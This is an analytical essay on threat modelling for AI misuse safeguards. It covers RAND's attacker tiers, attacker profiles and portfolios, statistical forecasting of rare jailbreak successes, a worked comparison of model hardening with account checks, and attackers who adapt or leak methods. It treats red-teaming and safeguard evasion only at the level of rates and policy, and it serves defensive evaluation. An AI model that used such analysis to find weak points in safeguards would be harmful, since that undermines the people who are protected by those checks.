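Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer in their safety policies to a scale from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It sorts the people who might steal an AI model into five tiers of "operational capacity". From lowest to highest, the tiers are amateurs, professionals making opportunistic attacks, criminal syndicates and insiders, the routine operations of institutions such as leading intelligence agencies, and the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Each tier has a matching security level, so a company at level 2 can probably stop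 most attackers from the bottom two tiers.

RAND combines funding, skill, staff and access into "a single scale", on which each tier can by definition do everything the tiers below it can. This makes the subsumption claim true by definition, but the people RAND places in the tiers don't always fit. The third tier contains both world-famous criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and an employee with no hacking skill may still get past defences that would stop a criminal group. RAND put them together because they cost about the same to defend against. The measures against each only partly overlap, so RAND's third security level requires both sets. The second level doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

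For some routes of attack, the attacker's tier may hardly matter. An engineer who talks too freely at a conference, for example, can give away a secret to anyone listening. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same five tiers to the theft of research ideas. The experts they consulted rated several routes that don't involve hacking, such as getting information from employees, as highly feasible for every tier from amateurs to states.

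RAND's scale doesn't account for motive, but it hardly needs to, because every attacker on it wants to steal the same thing. It also doesn't account for the number of attempts. RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation from each tier was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods, and RAND notes that the overall chance of success is higher if many attempts are likely.

### How AI companies describe attackers

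Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. The survey covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the descriptions concern skill or money. Microsoft distinguishes between low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors, while Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". The start-up Magic describes one attacker unusually exactly, as having the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate and spending three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attackers in these areas.

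Vague labels make results hard to compare. Two companies might both report that a model gives low-skilled people little help, even though one tested it with school leavers and the other with biology students. Zhang argues that such companies can appear to measure the same risk while using different baselines.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, ties the attackers that developers should consider to the danger of the model. If a model could significantly help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons, the case should cover well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and the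 help of recent PhDs. If a model could automate AI research, the case should cover teams backed by leading states. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them alone.

This is still a ranking of attackers by skill and resources, though Anthropic's plans take some account of how many attackers there are. For models that could automate research, Anthropic aims to improve its red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. That standard is harder to meet than the premise in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which only requires testers to be better on average than an individual novice.

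Government bodies have mostly avoided setting a scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, preferably along with the threat actors they considered and the assumptions they made. They should then list their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Naming the attackers first makes it harder for a developer to choose ones that the safeguards happen to stop. For hacking, the institute breaks the total risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. NIST explicitly includes motive, noting in draft guidance that misuse risk depends partly on malicious actors' "motivations, resources, and constraints".

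### Six ladders instead of one

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers, instead of labels such as "low-skilled". Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The 29 tiers allow 12,500 combinations.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|
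| Technical skill with AI | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Equipment and facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Neither the researcher nor the group is stronger overall, though a single scale might put both in the middle. The researcher has more knowledge and time, and the group is ahead on everything else. As with image attackers who work under different pixel limits, a good result against one doesn't guarantee a good result against the other. Because the researcher already knows the subject, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps expert participants with planning. For the group, Zhang suggests testing whether the model fills gaps in knowledge over several sessions.

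A tester can also use the profiles to decide when it is safe to skip an attacker. If another attacker is at least as high on all six attributes and wants to do the same harm, that attacker can imitate the skipped one, so the subsumption claim applies.

But a profile doesn't record what the attacker wants or how many such attackers there are. Zhang describes the researcher as ideologically committed and the group as out for money, but the six attributes don't include either motive. Someone who wants to humiliate an acquaintance and someone who wants to build a crude weapon could have identical profiles, even though they would ask a chatbot for very different things. An attacker portfolio adds aims and numbers to a set of profiles, so it lists the means, aims and number of each type of attacker a developer tests against.

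### Estimating rare failures from small tests

A small test can easily miss rare failures that large numbers of attackers will find. If an automated attack fails 1,000 times in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers measure this chance, which they call the question's elicitation probability, even when it is tiny, instead of recording only whether the first try got a harmful answer.

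Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. This is roughly the highest value a tester should expect to find among n questions. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k are positive constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in a small test.

Each time n grows tenfold, the left-hand side shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 questions and one in 10,000 for 1,000 questions. The left-hand side has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, Q is about one in 460 for 10,000 questions and one in 60 for 100,000. A chatbot that looked almost perfectly safe in the 100-question test would then give a harmful answer fairly often to at least one of the 100,000 questions.

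The researchers tested their forecasts on Claude models, using questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings in their main test, including samples of only 100, 72 per cent were that close.

The average error in that main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large could be small in absolute terms. Because the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, a low forecast isn't enough to clear a model for release, though a high one is a useful warning.

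Jones and colleagues also compared a stronger model for writing test questions with a cheaper, weaker one. In one case, the weaker model found the more dangerous question because it could make ten times as many attempts on the same budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63 per cent of the time, not much more than the 54 per cent from always choosing the model that won more often. They did better when the choice mattered more, picking correctly 79 per cent of the time when the two results differed more than a hundredfold.

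All these forecasts assume that later questions resemble the test questions and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The researchers checked the forecasts for increases of up to a thousandfold, whereas deployed chatbots handle billions of requests a day. A developer needs both the forecasts and an expert who studies the defence, because the forecasts don't account for attackers who adapt and the expert's results don't show how often ordinary questions fail.

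Attackers can also repeat a request, so a test's result depends on how many tries it allows. Zhang asks whether 5 tries or 100 better represent a given attacker. If each try has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the attacker succeeds at least once about 10 per cent of the time with 5 tries and about 87 per cent with 100.

Some requests succeed more often than others, so a simple average can mislead. Suppose half of all requests work on 10 per cent of tries and the other half on 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent, and a tester who applied it to every request would expect over 99 per cent of them to work within 100 tries. The true figure is about 55 per cent, because most of the difficult half would still fail. Testers can avoid this mistake by measuring how the share of successful requests rises with the number of tries. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hughes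 and colleagues which found that this share grows predictably.

### Three groups of attackers and two defences

Suppose a company can afford only one of two defences for its chatbot. The first, hardening, trains the model and its filters to resist the strongest known jailbreaks. The second, account checks, verifies users and limits what each account can do, which hinders crowds and scripts more than an expert with a verified account. The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

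| Attackers | Attempts per year | Harm per success | Success rate: hardening | Success rate: account checks | Total harm: hardening | Total harm: account checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Novices | 10,000 | 5 | 15% | 5% | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Automated | 10 million | 0.01 | 10% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| All | | | | | 19,500 | 8,000 |

The total harm with defence d is

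$$H(d) = \sum_{g} n_g\, s_g(d)\, h_g,$$

where group g makes n attempts, succeeds at rate s and does harm h with each success.

Testing with experts alone would favour hardening, because they succeed against it 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. Yet account checks lead to less than half as much total harm. The subsumption claim holds for both defences, since experts have the highest success rate against each. But experts cause only about a tenth of the harm that remains after hardening, so their success rate is a poor guide to the total.

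Hardening becomes the better choice if the harm per expert success is above about 4,833, nearly five times the figure in the table. If that harm is h, the total is 2h + 17,500 for hardening and 5h + 3,000 for account checks.

It also changes if experts' methods leak. If novices can copy a method and succeed as often as experts, the total rises to 22,000 with hardening and 30,500 with account checks. Suppose that novices have such a method for a share ℓ of the year. The totals are then

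$$H_{\text{hardening}} = 19{,}500 + 2{,}500\,\ell, \qquad H_{\text{checks}} = 8{,}000 + 22{,}500\,\ell.$$

Account checks remain better unless ℓ is above 57.5 per cent. But if automated attackers can also use the method, the totals become 19,500 + 12,500ℓ for hardening and 8,000 + 72,000ℓ for account checks, and hardening is better once ℓ passes about 19 per cent. Anthropic's upper estimate is that a public jailbreak would be available on 20 per cent of days, which would be just enough to change the decision.

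If a company could afford both defences and they worked independently, the success rates would multiply to 10, 0.75 and 0.05 per cent, and the total harm would fall to 1,425. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an attacker who is good at getting past one defence may also be good at getting past the other.

### What a test should report

To make this calculation for a real product, a company needs separate results for each type of attacker. It should describe whom each group of testers represents and what those people want, and report each group's success rate. A single worst-case score can hide nearly all the useful information, as it did for the image classifiers that all scored close to zero against 180 attacks.

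The report should state how many attempts the test included and how many are expected in use. If attackers can repeat requests, it should also show how their success rate rises with the number of attempts, because a person may stop after five tries but a script may continue all night.

Test results also need to include how much effort each success took, in hours and money, and how much time the unsuccessful testers spent. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model uses this effort to estimate how many novices would give up. Attackers can have the same success rate against two defences after a month of work, even though one defence holds for an hour and the other for three weeks.

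The report should also estimate the harm from each kind of successful attack. This estimate will be rough, but it will usually be more accurate than assuming that every success does equal harm.

Leakage is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. Testers can measure part of it by giving an expert's successful method to novices and to a program, then seeing how often it works for each. Anthropic did this with novices in its small trial. The company can then estimate how often methods become public and how long it takes to block them.

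Zhang suggests a way to stop companies from changing the attackers to suit the results. Each company would publish attacker profiles in its safety policy, and its report on each new model would explain how the tests matched them. An independent body could check both documents and keep a public register, with sensitive details removed. The body would record the profiles before anyone knew the results, as economists and medical researchers register their trial plans. Zhang's register would cover only the six attributes, but it could also include aims and expected numbers.

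### When the frequencies are guesses

Nobody knows how many novices will try to misuse a chatbot next year. Critics of a portfolio can fairly say that multiplying success rates by invented numbers makes the result look more precise than it is, and that a company could choose numbers that favour the defence it already has.

A company that leaves the numbers out and chooses by expert results alone is in effect giving every other group a weight of zero. It is better to guess the numbers and check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. In the example, account checks are still better than hardening if there are no novices, or if there are no automated attempts. Hardening would be better only if the company had overestimated both groups nearly fivefold. Rough guesses are good enough when errors that large wouldn't change the decision.

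Some data could also help a company estimate how many attackers have little money or time. Zhang set the tiers for money using a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 at 2026 prices. For time, Zhang used records of terrorist planning and of hacking. In about 42 per cent of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruder had been inside for a week or less before anyone noticed. But like the logs that careless intruders left behind, these data mostly describe people who were noticed.

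If no estimate of the mixture of attackers is credible, a company can prepare for the worst mixture, as with the minimax airport patrol. This approach gives up some performance if the actual mixture turns out to be milder.

### Attackers who move to the weak point

A portfolio with fixed numbers also leaves out how attackers respond to the defence. If account checks let experts succeed half the time, more experts may try. In the example, if experts made 33 attempts a year instead of 10, the total harm with account checks would rise to 19,500, the same as with hardening. Novices who can't get past the checks might buy a verified account or pay an expert. RAND similarly warns that, when protecting models from theft, strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others.

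How far attackers shift depends on how hard it is for them to shift. Switching to an uncensored model, as one intruder in Talos's logs did, takes almost no effort. Experts are harder to replace, and their number may not triple just because one company's defence is weak. But each new AI model that makes novices more capable could let more people exploit that weakness.

A worst-case test handles this better than a fixed portfolio because its result doesn't depend on who attacks. A portfolio can partly narrow the difference if every group of testers knows which defences are in place and chooses how to attack, as Nasr and colleagues want for expert red teams. Novice testers should be able to copy methods from the internet, and testers playing automated attackers should be able to spread their attempts over many accounts. The company also has to update the numbers after release. If expert attempts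 rise from 10 to 25 in the first six months, the company has time to add hardening before account checks become the worse choice.

### Harms too large to average

Some harms are so severe that preventing many small ones can't make up for them. Anthropic's policy on new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. For risks this severe, it makes sense to prioritize the strongest plausible attacker.

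The formula already does this to some extent. If each expert success did a million units of harm, the total would be about 2 million with hardening and 5 million with account checks, and the other groups would hardly affect the comparison. Choosing the defence with the lower total would still be a mistake if both were unacceptable. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one expert success is 89 per cent with hardening and 99.9 per cent with account checks. A company facing a catastrophic risk should therefore first set a limit on the chance of any success, reject every defence that exceeds it, and use total harm only to choose among the rest.

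A company that gives priority to the worst case still needs to count weaker attackers. If experts make ten attempts a year, each attempt must have less than about a 0.1 per cent chance of success to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 per cent. If novices could cause the same catastrophe with the model's help, as in the first of Anthropic's thresholds, and made 10,000 attempts a year, the success rate would have to be below about one in a million. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to make around three million attempts without a success, and Jones and colleagues have checked their forecasts only over a thousandfold range. The company would do better to reduce the number of people who can try, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2.
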